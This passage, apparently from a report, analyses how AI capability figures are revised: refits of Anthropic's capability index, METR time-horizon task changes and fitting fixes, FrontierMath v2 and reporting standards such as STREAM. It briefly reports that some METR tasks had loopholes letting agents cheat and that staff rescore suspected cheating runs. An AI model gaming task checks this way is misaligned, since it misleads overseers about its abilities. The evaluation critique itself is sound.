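| Mythos Preview, April | None | 25, according to the Opus 4.8 card | None, but in the chart legend | 1.86 to 4.3 | Chart only |
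| Opus 4.7, April | 1.0 above the trend (Mythos Preview 5.8 above) | 25, according to the Opus 4.8 card | 13.6 | Not directly affected | Trend within the error bars |
| Opus 4.8, May | 155.5 (Opus 4.7 154.1, Mythos Preview 158.3) | 11 | None | "Unchanged" | None in the text |
| Mythos 5, June | 161.29 (Mythos Preview 158.91) | 67 for Mythos 5 | None | None | Yes |
| Opus 5, July | 162.1 (Mythos 5 161.3) | 40 and 67 | None | "Unchanged" | Yes |
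| Mythos 5.1, September | 161.98 (Opus 5 160.73, Mythos 5 159.46) | 46, 64 and 97 | None | None | Yes |

Anthropic has published more detail about the scores over time, but less about the trend. At first, readers had to estimate scores from the chart, where Mythos Preview appears to score about 161. The cards have included exact scores since May and intervals since June. But the later cards refer readers to the Mythos Preview card for the method, and only that card gives the number of models in the fit. Anthropic hasn't published the full table of scores behind any edition, because many of the benchmarks are private.

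The meaning of n also differs between the two cards. In the Opus 4.7 card, n = 8 is the number of models in the trend line, while in the Opus 5 card, n = 40 is the number of benchmarks used to calculate one model's score.

In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic said the model would enter the slope analysis as a new frontier point, but the text gave no updated slope ratio. A rough calculation from the published distances suggests that adding Mythos 5 would have lowered the ratio for the Opus 4.6 breakpoint from about 3.6 to 2.5. That would have supported Anthropic's view that the pace wasn't accelerating further, though the ratio would still have been above 2.

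When Anthropic added Opus 4.8, it said the ratios were unchanged because the model was below the frontier. A weaker model doesn't add a point to the trend, but recalculating the index can still move existing points. The ratios stay exactly the same only if Anthropic keeps the old scores for the trend.

Opus 5 had the highest score at the time, but Anthropic left it out of the trend as a "non-frontier point" because its score was statistically indistinguishable from that of Mythos 5. Six weeks later, in the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic called Opus 5 "our previous frontier". The original rule skips only models that fail to advance the frontier, so Opus 5 would probably have counted toward the trend under that rule.

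### A hypothetical refit

Readers shouldn't subtract scores from different editions. In an invented example, model A scores 140 and model B scores 150 in the first edition. The developer then adds model C and refits all the scores, which can change those of A and B.

| Model | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 141 |
| B | 150 | 150.5 |
| C | Not included | 156 |

In the second edition, C scores 5.5 points higher than B. A reader who compares B's score from the first edition with C's from the second gets a difference of 6 points, half a point of which comes from the refit.

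The error also affects slopes. If B came out a year after A, and C half a year after B, the second edition gives slopes of 9.5 and 11 points a year, a ratio of 1.16. A reader who uses the old scores for A and B gets slopes of 10 and 12, a ratio of 1.2.

It's also unclear what the refit changed. The developer may have learned something new about A and B, or the whole scale may have changed, since multiplying the old scores by 0.95 and adding 8 gives the new ones. Some conversion like this fits any two pairs of scores, so a reader would need at least one more model that appears in both editions to start telling the two explanations apart.

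Epoch's public index has the same problem on a small scale. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.3, and a later Epoch table gives it 142.7. Neither figure is necessarily a mistake, but comparisons between o1 and another model should take both scores from the same table. Unlike Anthropic's index, Epoch's uses public benchmark scores, so an outsider with the data from both dates could rerun the fit and look for the results that moved o1 by 0.4 points.

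### The September refit

Anthropic's September refit changed scores by more than that. Mythos 5 fell from 161.3 to 159.46 and Opus 5 from 162.1 to 160.73. At the old trend of 13.6 points a year, the drop for Mythos 5 equals about seven weeks of progress.

Mixing editions here reverses the order of two models. The new model, Mythos 5.1, scored 161.98 in the September edition, which is below the 162.1 for Opus 5 in the Opus 5 card. When both scores come from the September edition, Mythos 5.1 is ahead by 1.25 points. Mixing editions also understates the rate of improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. The September scores show a gain of 2.5 points in twelve weeks, or 11 points a year, while using the June score for Mythos 5 gives 3 points a year.

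Anthropic warns readers that new values won't match old ones and says, correctly, that the shifts are well within its error bars. But those error bars are much wider than the gaps between recent models. Opus 5 moved by 1.37 points in the refit, more than the gap between it and Mythos 5.1.

The scale itself may have shrunk. Sonnet 3.5 is fixed at 130, and if every distance from 130 became 5% smaller, Mythos 5 would move to about 159.7 and Opus 5 to 160.5, both within 0.3 points of their published scores. Mythos 5.1 would then score nearly 164 on the old scale. Alternatively, extra benchmarks may have shown that both models were weaker than Anthropic had thought. For Mythos 5, it had 97 benchmarks in September, up from 67. Older models' scores from both editions would help to settle this, but Anthropic doesn't print them in the text.

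Anthropic may not have refitted Mythos 5 for the Opus 5 card in July. The score, both ends of the interval and the number of benchmarks all match the June card after rounding, which would be surprising if Anthropic had added a new model with 40 benchmark scores and rerun the whole fit. If it reused the June figure, Anthropic may itself have compared the two models using scores from different editions.

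### How wide the error bars should be

Anthropic calculates its intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0, extending almost twice as far above the score as below it. One would expect this when most tests are too easy, because a near-perfect score shows that a model is at least a certain strength but gives little information about how much stronger it might be. Anthropic had already identified the shortage of hard benchmarks as a problem for Mythos Preview.

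The intervals may still be too narrow. Each refit uses most of the benchmarks in the full set, so the results vary less than they would with fresh benchmarks. For a simple average, the spread across random 80% subsets is only half the usual standard error. Doubling the spread would correct for this, but Anthropic doesn't mention a correction. The refits also can't reveal a bias that all the benchmarks share, for instance if Anthropic mostly tracks skills that it trains its models to have.

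Even at their published width, the intervals allow a wide range of growth rates. Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview, and its card was published nine weeks later. That is a pace of 13.8 points a year, close to the old trend of 13.6. But if the errors in the two scores were independent, the pace could be anywhere from about −17 to 44 points a year, which includes both the old pace and twice the old pace. The errors are probably related, because both scores rely on many of the same tests, so the real range could be narrower. A reader would need the individual refits to calculate that range.

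For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the slope ratio changed. It wrote that these experiments confirmed the ratio's "relative stability", but in the conclusion it wrote that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. It didn't publish the results, so readers can't tell which description is more accurate.

### Why Anthropic doesn't blame the bend on AI

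The index can't show what caused a change in the pace of progress. Anthropic uses it mainly to rule out acceleration by AI, reasoning that if overall progress hasn't sped up, AI can't have sped it up dramatically. Anthropic couldn't make that argument for Mythos Preview, because progress had sped up, so it gave four reasons for thinking that AI hadn't doubled the pace.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify, who had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic admits that this is the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are sensitive, but it gave external reviewers more information.

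Anthropic also argued that the bend reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview, so any AI contribution would have come from earlier models. This is a good reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview, but it doesn't rule out AI as the cause, and the threshold applies whichever model caused the acceleration.

The other two reasons concern how much AI helps. Anthropic estimated that the productivity gains in its staff survey were too small to double overall progress, an estimate that Redwood Research disputed. When Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had competently carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic noted that it had checked only the positive claims, so it could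 have missed contributions nobody had reported.

Later models strengthened the case against a compounding acceleration driven by AI. Anthropic argued that such an acceleration should have put Mythos 5 even further above the old trend than Mythos Preview, and it didn't. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview's jump was probably a one-time event that raised the whole trend. The steady scores since then fit that explanation better than runaway growth, although the wide intervals would hide a moderate speed-up.

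The index could also rise steadily even if AI were contributing a lot. In the same card, Anthropic wrote that its use of recent models had been a key factor in maintaining the current pace. If progress would have slowed without AI, for example because the easy improvements had run out, AI could be responsible for much of the progress while the index showed no acceleration. Anthropic's argument for ruling out a large AI contribution would then fail.

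An average across many skills can hide gains in the few that matter most for AI research. METR tested Mythos 5.1 on a task in which the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. It found the performance consistent with an above-trend gain in specific skills relevant to AI research. METR suspected that these skills weren't enough to speed up research drastically, partly because the model remained below expert level at open-ended judgement. It based its assessment partly on scores from 212 benchmarks that Anthropic had supplied, compared with 46 for the model's index score. METR said it wasn't verifying whether the model met any of Anthropic's thresholds.

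### A correction that made progress look steadier

In June Anthropic also cited automated research tests as evidence that progress was on trend. One of them, similar to METR's task, measures by what factor a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic found that earlier runs had used whichever type of processor was available, so the scores depended partly on the hardware. It reran the test for ten models on a fixed processor, with about 30 trials each, and printed the old and new results side by side.

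Without the rerun, progress would have appeared to accelerate suddenly. Mythos 5 made training 69.61 times faster, which is 64% above the old score Anthropic listed for Mythos Preview (42.42) but only 14% above the new one (60.81).

However, the 8 April edition of the Mythos Preview card gives the score as 51.91, not 42.42, so the rerun raised the published result by 17%, not the 43% in Anthropic's table. Opus 4.6 also has two old scores, 30.09 in the June table and 34 in the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic may have updated the score after fixing a bug that limited how much text the model could use. If 34 is the right starting point, the rerun lowered the score by 10% instead of raising it by 2%.

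Anthropic did catch an error in a third old score, noting that the 16.53 printed in the Sonnet 4.6 card should have been 22.33. The wrong number is the same as Opus 4.5's score, so somebody probably copied it from the wrong column.

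## METR's time horizons and FrontierMath: tests corrected after results were cited

System cards, forecasts and news reports often quote results from organizations outside the AI companies, and those organizations correct their tests too. Among the most quoted is METR's time horizon, which describes an AI agent's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take a skilled person. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, fixed a statistical mistake in March and released another version in November. Epoch AI revised its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, in June.

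### From human working times to a horizon

METR introduced its time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Version 1.1 of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

METR posts its current results on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which also explains the method. METR pays professionals to try most of the tasks and, for each task, takes the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. If nobody has finished a task, METR usually relies on an expert's estimate.

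METR then has the AI agent attempt each task, typically six to eight times, and marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR (2026) gives the formula for the next step in a post on its modelling assumptions. An agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Software finds the values of h and β that best fit the agent's passes and fails. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same shape as the one behind Epoch's capability index, but here task difficulty comes from human working times instead of AI scores.

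For example, METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a horizon of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6, so the model should complete 82% of one-hour tasks, 70% of three-hour tasks and 50% of twelve-hour tasks. At 30 hours, which is longer than any task in the set, the predicted success rate is still 37%. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or a little over an hour here.

Some tasks are variants of each other, so METR groups them into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones. To calculate a confidence interval, METR repeatedly draws random samples of families, tasks and attempts and refits the curve each time. The interval is wide because it covers how much the estimate might change with different tasks.

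A 12-hour horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR times are new to each problem, so they are slower than somebody who already knows the code. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors complained that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

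### The larger task set of January 2026

On 29 January METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1. The new version added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. Many of the updated or removed tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let an agent cheat. METR also replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute.

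METR published the old and new horizons side by side. The table shows four of them in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |

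METR also tested Opus 4.5 on the old tasks in Inspect and got a time horizon of 270 minutes, so a reader can separate the effect of the tasks from that of the software. The horizon fell by 19 minutes with the change of software and rose by 50 with the change of tasks, although some of each difference is random variation between runs. Few system cards give enough detail to separate effects in this way.

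The new version also raised the estimated speed of progress, because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose. For models released since 2023, the doubling time for horizons dropped from 165 days to 131. METR described this as 20% more rapid progress, but a doubling time about 20% shorter means 26% more doublings a year.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had old horizons. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and some were too far behind the best models to affect the trend. Re-estimating GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR kept the old values for these three in its long-run trend and labels them on the chart. The trend's doubling time is 196 days in both versions, but this agreement is weaker evidence because both versions use the same measurements for the earliest points.

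Adding more long tasks narrowed the intervals. The set now has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But METR has measured human times for only five of those 31 tasks, compared with six of the original 14. Horizons depend on estimates of how long a person would take for the other 26.

### The March correction

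On 3 March, METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curve. Its software was supposed to find the values of h and β that best fit the results, but it also applied a penalty that grew with the square of β, so it favored curves that were slightly too flat. Statisticians often use this kind of penalty, called regularization, to stop a curve from following random noise, but METR concluded that it had no good reason to pull the slope toward zero.

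A flatter curve lengthens the time horizons of strong models and shortens those of weak ones. A strong model completes most of the tasks in the set, so its success rate falls to one half near the longest tasks, where METR has little data. If the curve descends more gradually, it reaches one half at a longer task length. A weak model fails most tasks, so a flatter curve reaches one half at a shorter length.

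A small change in the slope, β, can greatly change the 50% time horizon. If a model completes 80% of tasks that take a person 70 minutes, its 50% horizon is 11.8 hours with a β of 0.6 and 14.5 hours with a β of 0.55. This example is simplified, since METR's fix also changed the 80% horizons, but the difference is about as large as the correction to Opus 4.6.

METR had published a horizon for Opus 4.6 on 20 February, eleven days before the fix. It was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours, according to Blockchain News, which cites METR's post on X. After the fix it was 11 hours 59 minutes, about 17% lower. METR says the fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The 320-minute figure for Opus 4.5 also predates the fix, so it is probably too high.

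METR tested other reasonable choices and found that several change the results more than the mistake did. The table gives the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 under some of these choices.

| Analysis | Horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Before the fix | About 14.5 hours |
| After the fix | 11 h 59 min |
| As if it had passed every task under 15 minutes | About 9 hours |
| The same slope for every model | About 8 h 20 min |
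| Allowing for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, allowing for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

METR shows the same-slope result in a chart. The 8 hours 20 minutes is worked out backwards from METR's figure of 7 hours 51 minutes, which allows for errors in the human times and is 6% lower. All of these horizons except the last are within the interval METR announced in February.

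In the third row, better results give the model a shorter horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks. The formula gives such failures almost no probability unless the curve is shallow, so a few of them flatten the curve and move its 50% point to longer tasks. If the model had passed the easy tasks, the curve could fall more steeply and would reach 50% at a shorter task length.

METR tested each method by leaving out a family of tasks and predicting the results on them. The method in the fourth row, which uses one slope for all models, predicted best. By that method, the official horizon for Opus 4.6 is more than 40% too high. METR did not present any single alternative as the right answer, and it considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis.

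### How far an outsider can recheck a horizon

METR publishes its analysis code and the data from individual runs, and says that its public repository covers both version 1.0 and version 1.1, so outsiders can recompute the horizons in both. They should also be able to recompute the results from before and after the March fix. METR has published the faulty formula, which included a penalty controlled by a setting called C, then set to 10. The current code keeps the penalty but sets C to 100,000, which makes the penalty too weak to matter. Changing C back to 10 should reproduce the old horizons.

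The old numbers are harder to find. METR's results page lets readers switch between the two versions. In the page's one-line update for 3 March, METR states that it corrected a regularization mistake that affected its measurements, but gives no values. A chart in METR's March post compares each model's horizon before and after the fix, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February lists the correction among its publications. A reader who wants the exact February figure for Opus 4.6 has to find METR's post on X or refit the curve.

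The third-party *Autonomy frontier tracker* notes that METR's headline horizon for a new model can appear before the model is in the file of individual runs. Until the model is added, outsiders cannot recompute its horizon.

In October, Fithian (2026), who is outside METR, used its data to recompute the horizons of 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He did not assume that a task gets steadily harder for AI as the time humans need for it grows. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs again. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means that doublings of the horizon don't all represent the same amount of progress.

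The other reanalysis concerns the human times. METR leaves people's failed attempts out of its averages, and said in its March post that it had not been able to correct for this. In November, ErnestScribbler (2026) made the correction in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the horizons rose by 28 to 47%. The correction is reasonable, and it raises the horizons, whereas most of METR's own alternatives lowered them. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too. ErnestScribbler asks METR for the data to settle this.

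Outsiders can't rerun the full test, because only 34 of the 228 tasks are public. METR keeps the rest private so that developers can't train on them. Its staff also review runs in which an agent may have cheated and rescore some of them, and outsiders can't check the new scores on private tasks.

Removing the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, while most models' horizons change by no more than 10%. Nearly all of the drop comes from a handful of machine learning problems, including one that Opus 4.5 never solved and Opus 4.6 solved every time. METR concluded that a few tasks can change a horizon a lot, and pointed out that Opus 4.6 is good at this kind of problem in general. Opus 4.6 might instead have seen the solutions in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them.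 METR's explanation seems likelier, but outsiders can't test it properly without the private tasks.

### The November 2026 version

By May, the task set could no longer reliably measure the strongest models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it put a notice on the results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The full title adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure.

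Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one new test, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

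Longer tasks should make the time horizon estimates for the best models more reliable. Open-ended tasks address a different weakness. Software could check nearly all the old tasks automatically, but much real research needs judgement. People have to score the open-ended answers, however, and two careful scorers may disagree about whether an evaluation is useful. This makes a result harder for outsiders to recheck than a pass or fail on a coding task.

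Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted METR study from earlier in November, which suggested that AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. In August, Anthropic had reported that the pace had not doubled. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate without the redacted material, although they can refit a time horizon on a laptop.

### FrontierMath version 2

On 12 June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. Tier 4, the hardest of the four tiers, shrank from 50 problems to 43. If Tier 4 had errors at the same rate as the whole benchmark, about 21 of its original problems were faulty, and Epoch dropped 7 of them and repaired about 14.

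Errors like these matter more as models improve. If the answer key is wrong for 10 of 50 problems, a perfect model scores 80%, and people may mistake the missing 20% for a limit of its ability. A model that can solve only two or three problems loses much less, because it would have failed most of the faulty ones anyway. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, so the corrections probably did little to change the impression that models were bad at it.

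The percentage alone isn't enough to convert an old score to the new version. Suppose a model had solved 25 of the original 50 problems, seven of which were later dropped. It would now have solved between 18 and 25 of the remaining 43, or 42% to 58%, depending on how many of the dropped problems it had solved. Corrections to the remaining problems could change the score further. Epoch can re-mark a model's saved response if it changed only the answer to a problem, but if it changed the question, it has to run the model again, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by then.

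Epoch labels the new version "v2", so readers can tell which set a new score belongs to. It is less clear how many older models Epoch has rescored and whether it keeps their original scores beside the new ones. A Tier 4 score published before 12 June 2026 must come from the old set. A score published later without a version label could come from either set, especially if it is for an older model.

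The scores in OpenAI's launch post for Astra fit a total of 41 problems, not 43. That would make sense if Epoch had published two of the 43 as samples and left them out of the scoring. Outsiders can check this arithmetic, but they can't rerun the test because Epoch keeps most of the problems private.

A revision to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark the foundation released in March 2026, changed which model was in the lead. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score in the first version, with 0.37%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best in the April version, with 0.50%. If Opus 4.6 was in the March results, its score must have risen by at least 0.13 points, which is trivial on a test where people solve everything but large as a proportion. The 99.9% that OpenAI reported for Astra in September is 270 times the best score in the first version and 200 times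 the best score in the April one.

### Citations of the old figures

METR itself has failed to update an old number. In September 2026, the questions and answers on its results page still gave GPT-5 a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, the version 1.0 result. Version 1.1 had raised it to 3 hours 34 minutes in January, and the chart on the same page showed the updated result.

News reports also mix up the versions. Newsroom America writes that the original chart showed horizons doubling every four months. The 2025 paper's main result was a doubling time of about seven months. Version 1.1 has a figure of just over four months for models released since 2023.

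There is little sign that developers update such citations. The main changelog entries in Anthropic's system cards and OpenAI's Astra card mostly concern the companies' own tests, and none records a change to a METR horizon or a FrontierMath score. This is weak evidence, since a card that never quoted those figures wouldn't need a correction. Anthropic did update the Eleos findings in its Mythos Preview card, but that was one day after publication, when people were presumably still working on the card. METR and Epoch can revise their results many months after a launch, when the developer has moved on to another model.

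A developer doesn't always need to change the old document. A card that reports METR's estimate for GPT-5 as of August 2025 stays accurate after any revision, as long as it includes the date. Comparisons between models are more easily made wrong by a revision. In December 2025, METR's figures were 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 138 for GPT-5, a ratio of 2.1, so someone could correctly have written that Opus 4.5 had about twice the horizon of GPT-5. With the January figures of 320 and 214, the ratio is 1.5. A reader who takes the new figure for Opus 4.5 and the old one for GPT-5 from METR's page gets 2.3, which is wrong for both versions.

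## Reporting standards: STREAM and evaluation cards

Developers mostly decide for themselves which details of a test to publish. Since August 2025, researchers have proposed several standards for reporting tests, but these give much more guidance on presenting a result for the first time than on revising it.

### STREAM's 28 criteria

The most detailed proposal is STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has six groups of criteria. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed the checklist after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. The eight authors include staff from METR, GovAI and SecureBio, which designs some of the biology tests that developers use.

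| Group | Criteria | What a system card should include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger being tested for, the scores that would show or rule out a dangerous ability, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format, the source of the answer key, and details of any human or automated graders |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards that were on, and the methods used to get the model's best performance |
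| Model performance | 3 | Summary scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human results and how people took the test, or a reason for leaving them out and another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, a forecast, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, so no ordinary test has to meet all 28. A multiple-choice test, for example, doesn't have to meet the six criteria about graders.

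A card earns half a point on a criterion for meeting the minimum requirement, and a full point if it also has all or most of the items on a longer list. For uncertainty, the minimum is a measure such as a confidence interval, and full credit also requires the number of runs. A card that gives the number of runs but no such measure earns no points for this criterion, because items on the full-credit list don't count towards the minimum. McCaslin and colleagues consider a card insufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short of full credit on any criterion that applies.

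Developers can leave out hazardous details without losing credit if they confirm in the card that they shared those details with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides a statement about them. A model answer for the sample-question criterion blacks out the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps but still reports that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. As with METR's review of Anthropic's redactions, the public has only an outsider's assurance about the withheld details.

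STREAM grades how well a card reports a test, not how good the test is, so a card can get full credit for a wrong number. The incorrect biology scores in Anthropic's Opus 4 card would get the same credit as the corrected ones in the Opus 4.1 addendum. STREAM also ignores anything published outside the document being graded, so the addendum wouldn't change the original card's grade. That rule does save readers from searching several documents for the basic facts about a test.

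### Three cards from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), three of STREAM's authors then used the standard to grade the model cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three cards came out before STREAM, so the developers couldn't have followed it. The cards were also among the most detailed available, and other companies' cards were probably worse.

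Two analysts graded most tests separately and settled their differences in meetings with the third analyst. For lack of time, only one analyst initially graded the Gemini card. Before finalizing the results, the analysts sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

For each criterion, Reed and colleagues recorded the best result that any test in any of the cards achieved. On that generous measure, the cards met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, including eight fully. No card met the remaining seven even partly. The most notable gaps were sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a concrete description of the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

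Individual tests scored lower. Google's highest-scoring tests met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly. Reed and colleagues give 11 of 20 to OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, and 11 of 23 to Anthropic's selection from LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions.

Those last two totals look swapped. OpenAI had turned ProtocolQA into an open-ended test, which needs a grader, so at least 22 criteria should apply. LAB-Bench normally uses multiple-choice questions, to which at most 20 criteria can apply. If the totals are swapped, Anthropic's test met 55% of its criteria and OpenAI's met 48%, instead of the other way round. Reed and colleagues also give the criterion on sample questions three different numbers, only one of which matches STREAM.

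Their case studies show how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been saturated for both models, and readers of the card would not have seen that o3 had improved on o1.

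Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is uneven because the experts took a harder version of the test than the model did. Anthropic's card included a private test of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge but no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the test required factual recall or planning.

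Anyone checking the grading needs the same editions of the cards that Reed and colleagues used. For the Anthropic card, they cite the address of a stored file, which identifies the edition. For the Gemini card, they cite an address containing only the model's name, which Google could reuse for a later edition. If it did, the best clue to which edition they graded would be the date they opened the file, 9 October 2025.

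### Grading a table from 2026

STREAM doesn't yet cover cybersecurity tests, but McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending it to them would be relatively straightforward. OpenAI's August 2026 card for GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna includes a table of simulated network attacks, which is a good test of how the criteria apply to published figures. Most of the criteria concern the text around a table, but the ones below concern the figures. They are credited only for what the table and its pass rule report.

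| Criterion | What OpenAI gives | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of test items | Results on 12 scenarios for Sol and 13 for GPT-5.5, with "n/a" for the missing one | Half, because "n/a" doesn't explain the omission |
| Scoring method | A pass is at least one success in 16 trials | Depends on how the text defines a success |
| Summary score | 83.3% for Sol and 92.3% for GPT-5.5 | Half, because full credit needs a reason for choosing this measure |
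| Uncertainty and number of runs | 16 trials per scenario, with no count of successes | None without an interval or similar measure |

An interval would change how people read this table. Sol passed 10 of 12 scenarios. If the scenarios are a random sample of possible attacks, the Wilson interval for that pass rate is 55% to 95%, which includes GPT-5.5's score. The table therefore can't show which model is better at such attacks.

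STREAM's criterion on model versions requires developers to label the version used in each test and to state whether it is identical to the one they released. This would help readers tell the July and August versions of Sol apart.

### EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

Two other proposals have easily confused names. EvalCards, from November 2025, is a short form that a developer fills in for one model. Evaluation Cards, from June 2026, is an online tool that collects published results for thousands of models and flags what is missing. EvalCards' lead author, Ruchira Dhar, also worked on Evaluation Cards, as did Anka Reuel, one of the Stanford researchers who criticized the Astra card.

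The EvalCards form lists the languages and types of input tested, each benchmark with its score and prompting method, the safety tests, and any outside risk assessment. Dhar and colleagues tried to fill it in for three models from public documents. For OLMo 2, an open model, they found only one safety score, averaged over six datasets, so they couldn't tell how the model did on any particular risk. They found no safety tests for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base. Google mentioned a safety review of Gemini Flash 2.0 in its launch post but didn't give the findings.

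They also want developers to set up a procedure for challenging published claims, with a form, a named team, and response deadlines. A confirmed mistake should lead to a correction or another test. They found no such procedure for any of the three models. One would have helped readers who noticed that the caption in Anthropic's Opus 4 card no longer matched the corrected table above it.

Developers have been slow to fill in forms, so Evaluation Cards uses software to gather results from leaderboards, evaluation tools and volunteers. The software matches different names for the same model or benchmark, then files each score under a path, which makes the score much easier to trace. For example, the path for GPT-5's 0.994 on "MATH" shows that the score is the accuracy on the advanced problems in a 500-question version of the test, run by the company Artificial Analysis. However, the software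 treats "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as variant names, although the second is a dated snapshot, and merging them could hide the sort of change that a reader is trying to find.

The tool covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* gives 101,843 results and 10 interviews in its abstract, but 101,955 results and 12 interviews in its main text. Twelve is probably right, because the interviewees are labeled P1 to P5 and T1 to T7. The tool may have gained the other 112 results between drafts. That is too few to affect the main percentages, but readers can't tell which count the percentages use.

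The survey found that 96.5% of results, counted once for each combination of model, benchmark and measure, lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The maximum length of the model's output was missing for 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, for 93.9%. None of the results from tests of AI agents included information on the evaluation plan or its limits.

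The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the tool looks for, or three fields out of 28. This figure may be too low, because the tool takes its descriptions of benchmarks from a separate collection and found a match there for only 211 of the 635. A benchmark with a thorough paper of its own could still count as almost undocumented if nobody had added it to that collection. Since two thirds of the benchmarks have no match, the median benchmark is probably one of them.

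Only one party had published a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the tool uses the same threshold for a test of 30 questions as for one of 3,000. Still, disagreement in about half the cases is a good reason to be wary of scores that nobody else has reproduced.

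The tool has an optional field in which a developer can mark a model or benchmark as maintained, deprecated or superseded by a newer version. The survey found this field empty for every benchmark. Even if developers filled it in, it would not show that a single score had been corrected, because the label applies to a whole model or benchmark, such as the original FrontierMath.

### Credit for versions and corrections

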